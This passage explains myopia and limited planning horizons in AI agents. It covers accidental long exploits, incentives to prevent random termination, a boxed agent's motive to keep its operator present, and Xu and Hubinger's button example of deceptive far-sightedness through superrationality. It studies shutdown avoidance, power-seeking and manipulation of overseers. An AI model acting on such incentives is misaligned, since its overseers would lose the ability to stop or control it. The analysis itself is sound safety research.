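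An agent may also begin a long exploit by accident. Suppose it looks eight steps ahead and an exploit takes twelve. If the first four steps happen to give high reward for some other reason, the agent takes them and then finds the rest of the exploit within its limit. This is why Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee against long exploits, even with perfect optimisation, though they consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for exploits. Shortening the limit also doesn't always reduce the total reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

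### Limits made by random termination

A designer might try to impose a horizon by ending the run at random. A constant chance of ending at each step weights future rewards in the same way as a discount factor, but the agent may be able to prevent the run from ending.

Suppose the agent earns 1 per step and does not discount. With a 1% risk of termination at each step, it expects a total of 100. Halving the risk raises this to 200. If it could remove the risk and run for 10,000 steps, it would earn 10,000, so it would give up almost 9,900 to do so. An agent that discounts at 0.99 and faces no risk of termination also expects a return of 100, but it has no risk to remove. Training may not remove the motive to prevent termination. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, show under simplifying assumptions that trained agents are still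 likely to have incentives to seek power, in a setting where the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown.

The designer could instead draw the stopping step secretly in advance, count rewards only up to that step, and let the agent keep running. The agent would then gain nothing by staying switched on, provided it cannot alter the draw or the count. However, its expected total reward would exactly equal the discounted return, so every distant reward would again have a finite break-even ratio. Later rewards have zero weight only if the draw has a latest possible step.

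The boxed agent has a mild version of the same motive. If it expects a reward of 0.5 per step and the operator wants to leave with 60 steps remaining, it would lose an expected reward of 30, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room. The maximum length of the episode limits how much it can gain by doing so.

### The button

An agent that gives future reward zero weight may still act as if the future mattered. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that raises the agent's reward by 1 in this episode and lowers its reward by 10 in the next. Not pressing represents deception, since both give up reward now for more later. An agent that counts only the present episode seems certain to press, because pressing adds 1 whatever happened before.

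But the agent in the previous episode faced the same choice and probably reasoned in the same way. If the present agent treats its own decision as evidence of what its predecessor did, pressing suggests that its predecessor pressed too and that it has already lost 10. Let p be the probability that the two made the same choice. The expected reward is then 1 − 10p if the agent presses and −10(1−p) if it refrains, so refraining looks better whenever p is above 0.55. Although the agent still cares only about this episode, the same reasoning would lead it to refrain in every episode. This reasoning about similar agents is called superrationality.

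An agent's uncertainty about which step it is at can have a similar effect. Suppose instead that pressing takes 10 from every agent at a step after 1,000, including the agent that presses if it is past that step. An agent that puts the chance of being past step 1,000 above 10% will refrain. For example, it would refrain if it thought it was equally likely to be at any step of a 1,112-step run.

Doubt about whose action counts can also make a selfish agent cooperate. In another example from the post, two players receive 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the other −1. If a coin toss decides whether their moves are swapped, a lone defection gives each player an average of 0.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

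### Replies to the button

As a remedy, Xu and Hubinger propose building agents with what they call a dumb decision theory. Such an agent would defect against copies of itself, never doubt which step it is at, and never turn itself or a successor into an agent that reasons differently. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, meets some of these requirements. An agent that follows it presses the button because pressing now cannot change what its predecessor did. But it might see that agents with other decision theories do better, and modify itself to become one.

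One commenter felt "a sense of doom" about relying on AIs that are brilliant in most ways but kept dumb in a few. Someone replied that such an agent is different rather than dumb, and would think other agents were sacrificing reward for nothing. The commenter suspected that ensuring an agent reasons this way would be about as hard as giving it good goals.

The boxed agent may escape part of the problem. It plans from a record of what has already happened, so it knows its predecessor's choice and does not have to infer it from its own. It also plans with only its most probable model of the world, which the post suggests might protect it from doubts about where it is. A commenter objected that this discards small doubts but does not help if the agent thinks a misleading possibility, such as being in a simulation, is the most likely one.

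Another objection is that, by the usual definition of "episode", rewards should not carry over from one episode to the next. The reply was that the example lets them carry over on purpose, to expose far-sightedness that would otherwise stay hidden. Real episodes can also affect each other. Even with a boxed agent, the operator leaves the room and may act on the agent's advice before coming back.

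Pressing earns 1 more than refraining whatever the previous agent did, so training on this choice should strengthen pressing. One commenter therefore expects current methods to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such situations, if training includes them. The exception is selection between whole policies, which can favour cooperation, as in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues. The commenter was less reassured about an agent's uncertainty about where it is, because training seems to put little or no pressure on that uncertainty.
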